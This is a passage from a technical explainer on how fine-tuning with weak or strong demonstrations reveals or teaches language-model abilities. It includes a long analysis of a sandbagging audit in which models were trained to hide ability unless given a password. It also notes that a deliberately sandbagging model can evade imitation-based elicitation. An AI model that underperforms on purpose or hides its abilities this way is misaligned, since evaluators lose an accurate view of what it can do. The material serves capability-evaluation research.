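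The model's prior knowledge also seems to matter. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested hundreds of snapshots of two families of language models, saved during their original training. Only the later snapshots beat their weak demonstrators. In the paper's theory, which uses a much simpler model, the student improves at first and then gets stuck at a level set by the demonstrator's bias.

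When the demonstrator was much weaker than the student, Burns and colleagues often saw the student's accuracy rise and then fall before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the peak raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks and 5 on the preference task. They call this cheating because they needed the correct answers to find the peak. Greenblatt and colleagues found a much less pronounced peak with their locked models, so an evaluator can't count on one.

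Weak demonstrations may hold a score down even when they are all correct. A weak demonstrator solves mostly easy problems, so an evaluator who discards its mistakes is left with mostly easy examples. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy chess puzzles. The models improved on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. On their language tasks, however, large models trained only on easy examples often did well.

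### A guarantee that depends on disagreement

Under some assumptions, the student must beat its demonstrator by at least as much as the two disagree. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for tasks where the answer is a number. Let d(f, g) be the average squared difference between two sets of predictions. Then

**d(student, truth) ≤ d(weak, truth) − d(student, weak)**

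If the demonstrator's average squared error is 0.40 and the student's predictions differ from the demonstrator's by 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.25. The 0.15 is roughly the error that the student was unable to copy. If the student copies its demonstrator perfectly, they don't disagree at all, and the student does no better than the demonstrator.

The proof is geometric. The student's possible prediction rules form a region, and the demonstrator is a point outside it. Training picks the point in the region closest to the demonstrator, and that point is the trained student. If the region is convex (has no dents) and contains the truth, the lines from the trained student to the demonstrator and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of those two lines then add up to no more than the squared distance from the demonstrator to the truth,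 which is the inequality above.

Each step of the proof needs an assumption:

- The task uses squared error.
- The set of possible students is convex, which means that the average of any two of them is also a possible student. This holds if the evaluator trains only the last linear layer of a model, but generally not if all the weights change.
- One of the possible students is perfect.
- Training finds the student closest to the demonstrator across all possible inputs, and not only on a finite sample.

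Charikar and colleagues relax the last two assumptions, which adds error terms that shrink as the student gets more capable and the sample grows. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. It also partly relaxes the convexity assumption, which again adds an error term.

The guarantee is of little use for finding out what a model can do, because it assumes that the right answer is already within the student's reach. A model that lacked the ability could disagree with its demonstrator just as much and simply be wrong in other ways. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a bound for classification that allows for this. With d now standing for KL divergence and C for a constant,

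|d(truth, student) − d(truth, weak)| ≤ C √d(weak, student)

The student may be better or worse than its demonstrator, by an amount limited by how much the two disagree. Training reduces this disagreement, so the more successful it is, the less the student can outperform the demonstrator.

### Reading a low score

Suppose a demonstrator scores 40 and the model scores 46 after training on its answers. Turning the PGR formula around gives the score that the model would have reached with correct answers:

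ceiling = weak + (student − weak) / PGR

The ceiling is 52 if the PGR is 0.5, which was common for the largest students on the language tasks, and 100 if the PGR is 0.1, which was typical of the preference task. The evaluator doesn't know which applies, because calculating the PGR requires knowing the ceiling. If extra safeguards start at 60, the evaluator can't tell from a score of 46 whether the model needs them.

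The score establishes a minimum for what the model can do after that training. Even a poor demonstrator shows the model what format to use and that it should attempt the task, so a model that still scores 46 probably wasn't just refusing or misreading the instructions.

How strongly a low score suggests that a model lacks an ability depends on whether the demonstrator's errors are random or consistent. If they are random, a capable model should have been able to learn the right answers despite them, so a low score is fairly good evidence that it lacks the ability. A low score is much weaker evidence if the errors are consistent, because the model may have copied them. An evaluator can check for copying by counting how often the model and the demonstrator give the same answer. If the demonstrator is right on 40 questions out of 100 and the two agree on 75, they share at least 35 wrong answers.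 The model might have made some of those mistakes anyway, but so many shared errors should make the evaluator doubt that its score of 46 is its limit.

A low score is least informative about a model that sandbags deliberately, because the model can fully satisfy the training objective by matching the weak demonstrator's performance. Imitation doesn't reward it for doing better, whereas reinforcement learning after the weak demonstrations can reward correct answers directly.

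## When does a strong demonstrator teach a skill instead of revealing one?

A strong demonstrator brings the opposite risk from a weak one, because the score may reflect skill the model learned from the demonstrations rather than skill it already had. How likely this is depends on what the demonstrations contain and what the model already learned in *pretraining*, its original training on a large collection of text.

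### What a demonstration can contain

Suppose an evaluator tests whether a model can repair faulty programs that use an obscure database, and an expert writes the demonstrations. Each demonstration could supply several things.

| What the demonstration supplies | Example | Does it inflate the estimate of latent ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Answer format | Put the whole repaired program in one file | No |
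| A decision to try | Attempt a repair instead of refusing | No |
| A general procedure | Reproduce the fault, change one thing, run the tests again | Disputed |
| A task-specific fact | The database silently cuts off text after 255 characters | Yes, if the model didn't know it |
| The answer itself | The repair for a problem that is also in the test | Yes |

Fixing format errors and refusals removes what METR calls spurious failures, so it doesn't inflate the estimate.

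The debugging procedure is harder to classify as taught or revealed. The model's training data probably includes many descriptions of how programmers track down a fault, and an evaluator could reasonably put one sentence of such advice in a prompt. If that sentence is enough for the model to follow the procedure, the demonstration only revealed a skill the model already had. But an expert's demonstration also shows which change to try first and when to give up on an idea. A short prompt can't convey that judgement, so a model that learns it from demonstrations has arguably gained a new skill.

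When a demonstration uses a fact, it can be unclear whether the demonstration taught the model that fact. The model may already be able to state that the database cuts off long text but fail to use this when repairing a program. The evaluator can check by asking the model about the fact directly before training. If the model answers correctly, the demonstration taught it only when to use the fact.

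*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that early attempts to train open models on the outputs of proprietary models such as ChatGPT improved the open models' style and instruction following, but did little for their factual accuracy, coding or problem solving. Crowd workers who rated the answers had trouble noticing this. An evaluator who relies on human impressions could therefore mistake a copied style for a new ability. Grading against correct answers makes this mistake less likely.

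### How much a set of demonstrations can hold

A few demonstrations can't cover much of a subject. Donoway and colleagues illustrate this with a task made up of *n* concepts, all of which the model must see before it can do the whole task. If each demonstration covers one concept at random, the model needs n(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) demonstrations on average, or about 520 for 100 concepts. Five demonstrations would cover about five of those concepts, and 100 would cover about 63, because many would be repeats.

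A fact that matters for only 1% of the test problems can raise the score by about one point at most. So five expert demonstrations probably won't inflate the score much on a broad test, but they could on a narrow test where every problem depends on the same trick. If a broad test covers 100 concepts, several thousand expert solutions could cover each one many times, and training on them could teach the model the subject.

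The number of demonstrations can be a misleading measure of how much information they contain, though, because they vary so much in length. The password-locked models needed a few hundred single-letter answers to show a multiple-choice ability they already had. A choice between four options carries at most 2 bits, so 300 answers carry at most 600 bits, the same as 75 characters of text stored at 8 bits each. One long worked solution can contain more information than that.

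### Measuring what the model absorbed

Donoway and colleagues' measure of absorbed information, *excess description length* (EDL), replaces the count of demonstrations with a count of bits. The cost of an answer is its training loss expressed in bits, −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it, so an answer with a probability of 25% costs 2 bits. The evaluator records the cost of each demonstration just before the model first trains on it and adds up these costs. From the total, the evaluator subtracts what the same number of new examples would cost the finished model:

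**EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ_final)**

ℓ is the loss on the *i*-th of *n* demonstrations, θᵢ₋₁ is the model after training on the earlier demonstrations, and L_test(θ_final) is the final model's average loss on unseen examples.

Two hypothetical models train on 100 four-option questions. Both start with a loss of 2 bits per question, the level of random guessing, and both end at 0.3 bits. The first already has the subject knowledge and drops to 0.3 after a single demonstration. Encoding the answers in its demonstrations takes 2 + 99 × 0.3 = 31.7 bits, and the finished model would need 30 bits for 100 new questions, so its EDL is 1.7 bits. The second has to learn the subject, and its loss falls steadily from 2 to 0.3 over the whole set. Encoding its answers takes about 115 bits, for an EDL of about 85. The two models finish equally good at predicting the answers, but the second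 absorbed about 50 times as much information during training.

Donoway and colleagues tested models of 1 to 14 billion weights on arithmetic and reasoning. When a model already had the skill, the EDL per token fell steadily as the training set grew. When it lacked the skill, the EDL per token rose at first. To test whether prior knowledge caused the difference, they first taught models a relevant skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. Training on the target task then looked like elicitation and took roughly 10 to 100 times less information. When they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, the EDL fell to almost zero.

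*Bits That Count* reports the same contrast on a wider range of tasks, including reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large share of a model's best performance. Teaching a model to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

Training very few weights also limits how much a demonstrator can teach. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 weights can hold at most 3,200 bits, the equivalent of 400 characters. So on some tasks, the model can't have needed to store much new knowledge to achieve half of the improvement.

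But a low EDL doesn't rule out teaching. Suppose a laboratory procedure works at only one of 1,000 plausible temperature settings. The right setting takes about 10 bits to specify, and a model that doesn't know it might fail every time. One demonstration could supply those 10 bits, and the model would have learned something new.

A high EDL is also ambiguous, because the new examples come from the same source as the demonstrations. Learning to predict a weak demonstrator's mistakes, or a strong demonstrator's habitual phrases, raises a model's EDL. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens of the answer, which excludes the format. This works better for short answers than for long worked solutions, where the reasoning is part of the skill. They also warn that EDL depends on the training method, so comparisons between models should keep the method fixed.

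### Solving a problem once in 256 attempts

An evaluator can also check whether the model sometimes solved a problem before training. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Estimating it from only *k* answers gives a noisy result, so Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use a standard estimator. They sample a larger number *n*, count the correct answers *c*, and compute

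**pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)**

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If *c* of the *n* answers are correct, C(n − c, k) of those choices contain only wrong answers. For example, if a model gives 10 answers to a problem and 2 are correct, there are 120 ways to choose three, and 56 of these contain no correct answer. So pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%, while pass@1 is 20%. The result for a whole test is the average over its problems.

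With a large *k*, the measure picks up abilities that a single attempt would usually miss. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. But a model that fails all 256 times may still be able to solve the problem. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* that 256 failures show with 95% confidence only that the model's chance of success per attempt is below about 1.2%.

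Lucky guesses are another difficulty. On four-option questions, a model that guessed at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 256 attempts, so pass@256 would not measure its ability. Guessing is much less of a problem in programming, where solutions must pass a set of tests. For mathematics, Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 grade-school problems they checked, and for 5 of 6 from a much harder competition set.

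A model can have a high pass@256 without high latent ability, since a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts can't do the task on demand. Whether such rare successes matter depends on the threat. Someone writing attack code may be able to run 256 versions and keep the one that works, but few people could try 256 laboratory protocols.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues used pass@k to compare two ways of improving a model. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely, all without a demonstrator. *Distillation* trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so it is supervised fine-tuning with a strong demonstrator.

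Reinforcement learning made the models more reliable but didn't widen the range of problems they could solve. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on 821 mathematics problems kept out of training.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps of reinforcement learning | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

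The chance of success on one attempt nearly tripled, while the share of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts fell by about 5 points. By contrast, a Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, scored clearly above the original at every number of attempts (*k*). Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training, called distillation, can expand what a model is able to do. For an evaluator, that expansion is teaching gain, though this evidence comes from a single distilled model.

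To find out what the distilled model had gained, Kim and colleagues compared three versions of a model with 1.5 billion weights: the original, DeepSeek's distilled version, and one they trained themselves, which was meant to learn better reasoning without new knowledge. DeepSeek's version had trained on about 800,000 responses. For their own version, the researchers sampled 256 answers from the original model to each of 7,500 problems and discarded the problems it never solved. QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, then wrote solutions to the rest, and the researchers kept up to four correct ones per problem.

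Their version solved 68% of the problems on a standard mathematics test in one attempt, up from 60%, but with many attempts per problem the original caught up. Their version had become less likely to solve some of the hardest problems. Of the 18 that the original solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, it no longer solved 7 at all. DeepSeek's version lost only 2 of the 18. On a recent competition, AIME25, DeepSeek's version reached a pass@256 of 70.0%, against 56.7% for the original, and doubling the original's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score. The competition has only 30 problems, so the gap is four problems, but the researchers found a similar pattern on the other test.

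Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation widens a model's range only when it brings new knowledge. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out others. DeepSeek's version had at least 25 times as many demonstrations, which came from a different teacher and probably included harder problems, and any of these differences could explain the different result. The teacher in the smaller experiment may also have used a theorem that the student didn't know, even on problems that the student sometimes solved. Both models in the study were small and worked only on mathematics.

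A demonstrator can raise a model's score substantially even if it can't solve more problems than that model. In another experiment, Kim and colleagues trained the original model on its own correct answers, which raised its test accuracy by less than a point, from 62.6% to 63.4%. When they used correct answers from a version of the same model that had been through reinforcement learning, accuracy rose to 74.2%. Given 256 attempts at each test problem, that version solved no more of them than the original did, so by pass@256 almost all of the 11.6-point improvement looks like elicitation. Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that reinforcement learning had produced better answers than the original model could give, which would make some of the improvement teaching. This is the dispute over procedures again, and pass@k doesn't settle it because it measures only whether an answer is right, not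 how the model reached it.

Later replies to Yue and colleagues mostly concern reinforcement learning. According to *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), some studies found that reinforcement learning improves reasoning when the measure includes the steps as well as the final answer. Another found that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model solves. These results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do. They don't challenge the finding that a strong teacher can add something new. However, the paper notes that the outcome of large-scale distillation depends on the teacher's quality, the number of its solutions and the mix of problems.

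### Can 817 solutions teach competition mathematics?

Some researchers think that small, carefully chosen sets of demonstrations mostly reveal what the model learned in pretraining. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) present the best-known evidence in *LIMO*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 solved problems, and its accuracy rose from 16.5% to 57.1% on the AIME24 competition and from 79.4% to 94.8% on MATH500, a broader and easier test. They think the model already had the mathematical knowledge, and the demonstrations showed it how to use that knowledge in long chains of reasoning.

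To test this, they trained an older Qwen model of the same size and design on the same 817 solutions. Its pretraining had included poorer mathematical data, and it reached only 10.0% on AIME24 and 60.4% on MATH500. The demonstrations weren't enough by themselves. But better pretraining can also help a model learn from demonstrations, so the newer model could have learned new methods that the older one couldn't follow.

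The training set was also more substantial than its small number of examples suggests. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and kept ones that even strong reasoning models often failed to solve. The solutions came from human experts and several models, including DeepSeek-R1. Each example could run to 16,384 tokens, so the whole set could contain up to 13 million. Ye and colleagues measured accuracy on single attempts, which would rise whether the solutions taught the model something new or only elicited what it already knew.

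They also varied the quality of the demonstrations by sorting solutions to 500 of the problems into five grades, based on how well each solution was organised, explained and checked. Models trained on the best grade scored about 15 points higher on AIME24 and about 12 points higher on MATH500 than models trained on the worst. The problems were the same for every grade, so the difference must come from the solutions. The better solutions demonstrated a better procedure, so the gain could again count as either elicitation or teaching.

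Ye and colleagues' comparison with larger sets shows that more demonstrations don't always raise scores, which limits the opposing view that scores keep rising because models learn from the added demonstrations. Across ten tests, the untrained model averaged 49.9%. Training on 100,000 solutions from a collection called NuminaMath lowered the average to 32.3%, while 114,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1 raised it to 58.3%. The 817 selected solutions raised it to 72.8%. The NuminaMath result is a large elicitation shortfall, since the model scored higher before any of this training.

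Large training sets may still teach new skills, even though a small set can beat a large, badly chosen one. DeepSeek's distilled models could solve a wider range of problems after training on 800,000 responses. In experiments by Donoway and colleagues, teaching a model a skill it lacked took far more information than drawing out one it already had.

### Which tasks leave room for teaching

The newest evidence favours the elicitation view when the training set is small and pretraining covered the subject well. *Bits That Count* found elicitation across several kinds of task, and Kim and colleagues' smaller training set raised accuracy without widening the model's range. If a few short demonstrations sharply raise a model's score on school science or standard mathematics, most of the increase probably comes from ability the model already had.

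Teaching is more likely when the task depends on facts or operations the model never learned, and when the demonstrations are numerous or long enough to supply them. This may often be true of evaluations of dangerous abilities. Much of what skilled laboratory workers know is never written down, so their demonstrations may contain information that was in no pretraining text. Programming is better documented, but a test may still depend on an obscure flaw in a particular system. The experiments on mathematics and general reasoning provide little evidence about either case.

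How the score changes as demonstrations are added gives an evaluator some evidence. If the score jumps after a few demonstrations and then levels off, the model probably had the ability already. A score that keeps climbing over thousands of long solutions suggests teaching, especially if the model also begins to solve problems that it failed in hundreds of earlier attempts. A slow climb with very short demonstrations is harder to interpret, as with the locked models on multiple-choice questions. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator may need a control model that is known to lack the skill. Even a sudden jump could come from teaching the model a single missing trick, which matters for the UK AI Security Institute's test with one demonstration from a stronger model.

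## How much did one demonstration from a stronger model raise scores in the UK AI Security Institute's test?

Training on one solution written by Claude raised a model's score on a set of hacking puzzles from 28% to 64%. Researchers had built this model, called Oak, to hide some of its ability unless given a password, but the password raised its score only to 41%. Oak may have learned some of the skill behind the other 23 points from Claude's solution, but it seems to have had most of that skill before the researchers modified it.

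Oak comes from *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, carried out the study with FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team, the builders, prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a trigger. A second team, the auditors, had to find those two without knowing how the builders made the models.

### One transcript, repeated up to 64 times

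At first the auditors could prompt the models and inspect their internal activity but not train them, and they classified only one of the five correctly. In a second phase, they could train the models on up to sixteen demonstrations from a stronger model. The limit reflected how few transcripts people could write by hand for a real evaluation. The auditors used only one demonstration per test. They expected it to unlock a hidden ability but do little for a model without one, and they had checked this on models from a practice round.

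The demonstrator was Claude Opus 4, according to the methods appendix, though the rules of the game mention Claude Opus 4.1. For each model and test, the auditors looked for a question that Claude consistently got right and the model consistently got wrong. They then trained the model on Claude's transcript for up to 64 *epochs*, or passes through the transcript. They set the size of the training steps by hand so that the model would master the question around the middle of the run. They compared scores at 0, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 epochs and kept the epoch with the largest gain on the test.

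Both choices make a large gain more likely. A question that only Claude can solve is more likely than a random one to involve knowledge the model lacks, and the best of six scores tends to be inflated by luck.

### Scores above what the password unlocked

Both underperforming models started as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and the builders trained them to imitate a much smaller Llama model. Cedar underperformed broadly, while Oak underperformed only at *capture the flag*, in which a model runs commands on a computer to find a hidden piece of text. The version used here had 78 puzzles.

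The other tests were BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), BigCodeBench (programming), GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) and tic-tac-toe against a program that plays perfectly. The last column below shows results for the unmodified 70B model after the same training. All figures are percentages.

| Model and test | Default | With password | After training | Original model | Original after the same training |
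|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak, capture the flag | 28 | 41 | 64 | 56 | 63 |
| Cedar, capture the flag | 31 | 58 | 59 | 56 | 63 |
| Cedar, GPQA Diamond | 37 | 45 | 54 | 49 | 55 |
| Cedar, BIG-Bench Hard | 75 | 90 | 92 | 89 | 91 |
| Cedar, BigCodeBench | 44 | 48 | 53 | 48 | 50 |
| Cedar, tic-tac-toe | 59 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In every row, the score after training is higher than the password score. Cedar's gain averages about 4 points and is largest on GPQA Diamond, at 9 points. Cedar finished within 4 points of the trained original on every test, sometimes above it and sometimes below. Training on one transcript seems to have removed the lock and then raised scores by roughly as much as it would have for a model that was never locked.

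Much of Cedar's gain can't have come from anything Claude taught it about the task. When the auditors trained Cedar on a transcript of a GPQA Diamond science question, which contains nothing about hacking, its capture-the-flag score rose by 17 points and its tic-tac-toe score by 41. Training on a capture-the-flag transcript raised the capture-the-flag score by 28 points, so Cedar could make about 60% of that gain without seeing a hacking demonstration.

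AISI's December 2025 summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, says that one example restored full performance in every instance. That is fair if full performance means the password score. AISI adds that the method may not be feasible for messier, open-ended tasks, where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate.

### Gains in models that hid nothing

The auditors had hoped that only the underperforming models would improve much, but others improved too. The next table gives the gain in percentage points for five models without a lock. The builders gave Baobab and Maple odd habits as a distraction, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. Yew is the 8-billion-parameter Llama model with extra layers that do nothing but make it look much larger. A dash means the study gives no result.

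| Model | BIG-Bench Hard | BigCodeBench | Capture the flag | GPQA Diamond | Tic-tac-toe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | 0 | 2 | – | 10 | 70 |
| Maple | 0 | 0 | – | 5 | 54 |
| Yew | 6 | 0 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Llama 8B | 10 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| Llama 70B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 0 |

The tic-tac-toe gains are the easiest to explain. The opponent always answers the same moves in the same way, so a model can succeed every time by repeating the moves in Claude's transcript. Baobab went from 28% to 98%, but it may have learned nothing about the game beyond that one sequence. METR warns about this case, where the training data contains the answer to the test. Maple reached only 59%, so copying a known sequence through the game's tools wasn't easy for every model. Putting a successful transcript in Maple's prompt, without training, had already raised its score from 5% to 48%.

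Baobab's 10-point gain on GPQA Diamond is harder to interpret. The builders had given Baobab its odd habits by training it on about 7,000 correct responses from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, including some to GPQA Diamond questions. Its score on that test rose from 42% to 55% before the auditors saw it, perhaps partly because it remembered answers. Taylor and Bloom, two of the researchers, suggest in a commentary that such training may teach a model the task while also giving it a habit that lowers its score. Further training that removes the habit would then reveal the skill. If that happened here, Claude's transcript uncovered a skill that other strong demonstrators had taught Baobab earlier. The auditors took the 10-point gain as a sign of hidden ability and wrongly kept Baobab on their list of suspects.

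The auditors used the 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a trusted reference because they knew it wasn't hiding any ability. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard rose 10 points with a Claude transcript from that benchmark, and just as much with a Claude transcript of a programming task. So the gain probably didn't depend on facts about the reasoning problems. The transcripts may have passed on something more general, such as working in smaller steps or checking an answer before giving it. Whether that counts as teaching is disputed, as it was for the debugging procedure in the previous section.

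The gains in the table average about 4.6 points, excluding tic-tac-toe. An evaluator who trains an honest model on one transcript from a stronger model and picks the epoch in this way might expect a rise of that size.

### Where Oak's 36 points came from

Oak's gain is much larger than 4.6 points, and much larger than the amount it was hiding. The researchers point out that it could have misled the auditors about how much Oak was holding back, since the password was worth only 13 points. (In the end it misled nobody, because the auditors ran out of time before training on tasks that need tools. The capture-the-flag result for Oak dates from after the game.)

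The other scores on the same test divide the 36 points into steps:

- 13 points, from 28% to 41%, are the ability that the password unlocks.
- 15 points, from 41% to 56%, separate the unlocked Oak from the original model.
- 7 points, from 56% to 63%, separate the original model from the original after the same training. (In the run with the training, the original started at 57%, so its measured gain was 6.)
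- The last point, from 63% to 64%, is too small to mean anything.

The 15-point step is probably accidental damage from the training used to make Oak, which the password can't undo because it only switches off the imitation of a weaker model. According to Taylor and Bloom, it was hard to fine-tune the models without making them worse at tasks that need tools. Baobab and Maple had no lock, yet each scored 11 points lower on capture the flag than the model it came from. Oak also did worse at tic-tac-toe, scoring 39% even with its password, compared with 100% for the original model, although timeouts made that test unreliable for Oak.

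Oak's broken tool use may also explain how a single transcript raised its score so much. Oak usually failed at capture the flag because it wrote its commands in a slightly wrong format that the software couldn't run. The builders noted that software that accepted this format might remove the gap between the locked and unlocked scores altogether. Claude's transcript contained correctly written commands, and Oak was trained on them up to 64 times. Training Oak on a reasoning transcript, which contained no commands, raised its reasoning score by 7 points but did not change its hacking score.

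A wrong command format is a spurious failure in METR's sense, so correcting it only removes a shortfall. To find out how much of the gain came from correcting the format, one could count the badly formatted commands with and without the password, before and after training. If training nearly eliminates them but the password alone does not, format also accounts for most of the 15 points.

Oak does not fit well with the definition of latent ability as the best score under some reasonable prompt. The best prompt anyone found was the password, and the auditors' own prompts raised Oak's score by only 8 points. Under that definition, all 23 points above the password score count as teaching gain. But the original model solved 56% of the puzzles with an ordinary prompt, and it is hard to believe that one solved puzzle taught Oak 15 points' worth of hacking that happened to match what it had lost.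 It is more plausible that the skill was still in the weights and no prompt could reach it. If so, Oak's password score is too low to use as the known value of its latent ability, which explains most of the overshoot.

That leaves about 7 or 8 points above the original model for teaching, luck and anything else. Some of this gain could be trivial, since solving the puzzle in Claude's transcript would add 1.3 points if it stayed in the test, because the auditors' method picks a puzzle that the model used to fail. Teaching could also account for part of the 15-point step if Oak learned Claude's way of working instead of recovering its own, and the score would be the same either way.

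When an evaluation estimates what an adversary could achieve, it doesn't matter where the points came from. Someone with Oak's weights and one transcript from Claude could probably reach 64% too, unless chance inflated the score.

### What picking the best epoch adds

Test scores vary by chance, because a model can solve a puzzle on one attempt and fail it on the next. Suppose a model's true score is 57%, training doesn't change it, and the model scores 55%, 59%, 56%, 60%, 57% and 55% at six checkpoints. The average is 57%, but an evaluator who keeps only the best score reports 60%.

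If the chance errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected best of *k* scores is

**E[best of k] = true score + c_k σ**

where c_k depends only on *k*. It is 0 for one score, 0.56 for two, 1.27 for six and 1.87 for twenty.

Yew computes exactly the same thing as the 8-billion-weight Llama model, so the differences between their scores give a rough value for σ. Before training, their scores differed by 1 to 4 points on the four tests other than tic-tac-toe, which suggests a σ of about 2 points. If a model attempts each of the 78 hacking puzzles once and solves about 60%, its σ is at most √(0.6 × 0.4 / 78), or about 5.5 points. Several attempts per puzzle would lower that figure, while timeouts, which Taylor and Bloom describe as a significant source of variation, would raise it.

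| Checkpoints compared | Expected inflation if σ is 2 points | Expected inflation if σ is 5.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 10.3 |

So the choice of epoch alone could add 2.5 to 7 points to the score of a model that training hadn't changed. The honest models gained 4.6 points on average, and the original 70B model gained 6 on capture the flag, or about five puzzles. Selection could explain at least half of the typical gain, and perhaps all of it. This calculation assumes that every checkpoint is equally good. If one is clearly better than the others, the evaluator will usually pick it for that reason, and luck will add less to the score.

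The gains in the table also fit this explanation because none is negative and five are exactly zero, although one of those five belongs to a model that already scored 100%. With the untrained model among the candidates, training that made a model worse at every later checkpoint would show up as no change.

At least some of the improvement in honest models is likely to be real, though, because selection can't explain all of it. For luck to add 23 points to Oak's score, σ would have to be about 18 points. Selection also doesn't easily explain how a programming transcript improved the reference model's reasoning, because the researchers chose that checkpoint by its programming score before testing its reasoning.

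Greenblatt and colleagues also used test scores to choose the stopping epoch, but they averaged three runs first, which reduces the effect of luck. An evaluator can remove that effect by choosing the epoch on one set of questions and reporting the score on another.

### One demonstrator throughout

Claude wrote the transcript in all of these comparisons. The researchers didn't try a weaker demonstrator, a human expert, or successful transcripts from the original Llama model, so we can't tell from their results whether a strong demonstrator causes larger gains. On Oak's test, a transcript of the original Llama solving a puzzle would have contained the same correctly formatted commands as Claude's, and might have raised the score nearly as much.

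The demonstrator's relative strength varied a little, because the same Claude model trained students of different ability. Excluding tic-tac-toe, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained 7 points on average and the 70-billion-parameter one gained about 4. One would expect this if a demonstrator further ahead of the student had more to teach it. But the smaller model also had more room to improve and was trained with steps four times as large. Yew's result is another reason not to read much into the difference. Yew is the same model as the smaller Llama, trained with steps half the size, and it gained nothing on BigCodeBench, where the smaller Llama gained 8 points.

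## Can a demonstrator be too strong, or too different, to imitate?

Excellent demonstrations can also keep a score low. The model may be unable to reproduce them, or in trying to, it may abandon methods that suited it better. Greenblatt and colleagues encountered this problem with code critiques, the only task where good demonstrations left much of the hidden ability unrecovered.

### Critiques the model couldn't copy

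To make the critique task, Greenblatt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to put a mistake into each of its solutions to the programming problems and explain why the new version was wrong. Each request included two sample critiques, picked at random from 17 that the researchers had written. This produced 3,726 valid explanations, the *reference critiques*. The model under test saw only the faulty program and had to explain what was wrong with it.

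For scoring, an OpenAI model converted each critique into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A critique passed if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the reference critique's was above 0.8 (1 means they point in the same direction). The researchers chose this threshold because it agreed best with their hand labels for 50 critiques. They call the method imperfect, but found it about as informative as asking GPT-4 for a rating, and much cheaper.

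The demonstrator was perfect by this measure, because a reference critique always matches itself. Yet the locked model's score levelled off far below its password score, however many reference critiques it trained on. Training on critiques from the strong policy instead almost closed the gap.

The paper offers two explanations. One is that the model couldn't fit the reference critiques well. The other is how the strong policy was trained. It first learned from reference critiques, then went through a form of reinforcement learning. In each round it wrote two critiques per program, and training favoured the one closer to the reference. This worked better than imitation alone.

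Both explanations can be true. The extra training explains why the password score was so high, and the poor fit explains why reference critiques couldn't bring the model up to it. Supervised fine-tuning worked with the strong policy's critiques, so the method itself wasn't the obstacle. GPT-4 also had an advantage that no student could copy, because it had planted the mistake and didn't need to look for it, so its explanations may have left out the search that the model needed to learn.

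Unlike the locked model, an ordinary model wouldn't have practised such critiques beforehand, and its evaluator would have no strong policy to sample from.

### Small models and long solutions

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, compared demonstrators by fine-tuning ten student models from the Qwen and Llama families on each demonstrator's solutions to problems from the 7,500-problem MATH training set. In each comparison, they kept only problems that both demonstrators had solved, so neither set of solutions contained more wrong final answers than the other.

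The first comparison was between long and short reasoning. QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long solutions that tried several approaches and revisited earlier steps, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size, wrote short ones. The second comparison was between demonstrators with 72 billion and 3 billion weights. The table gives each Qwen student's average percentage score on five mathematics tests.

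| Student's weights | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B demonstrator | 3B demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
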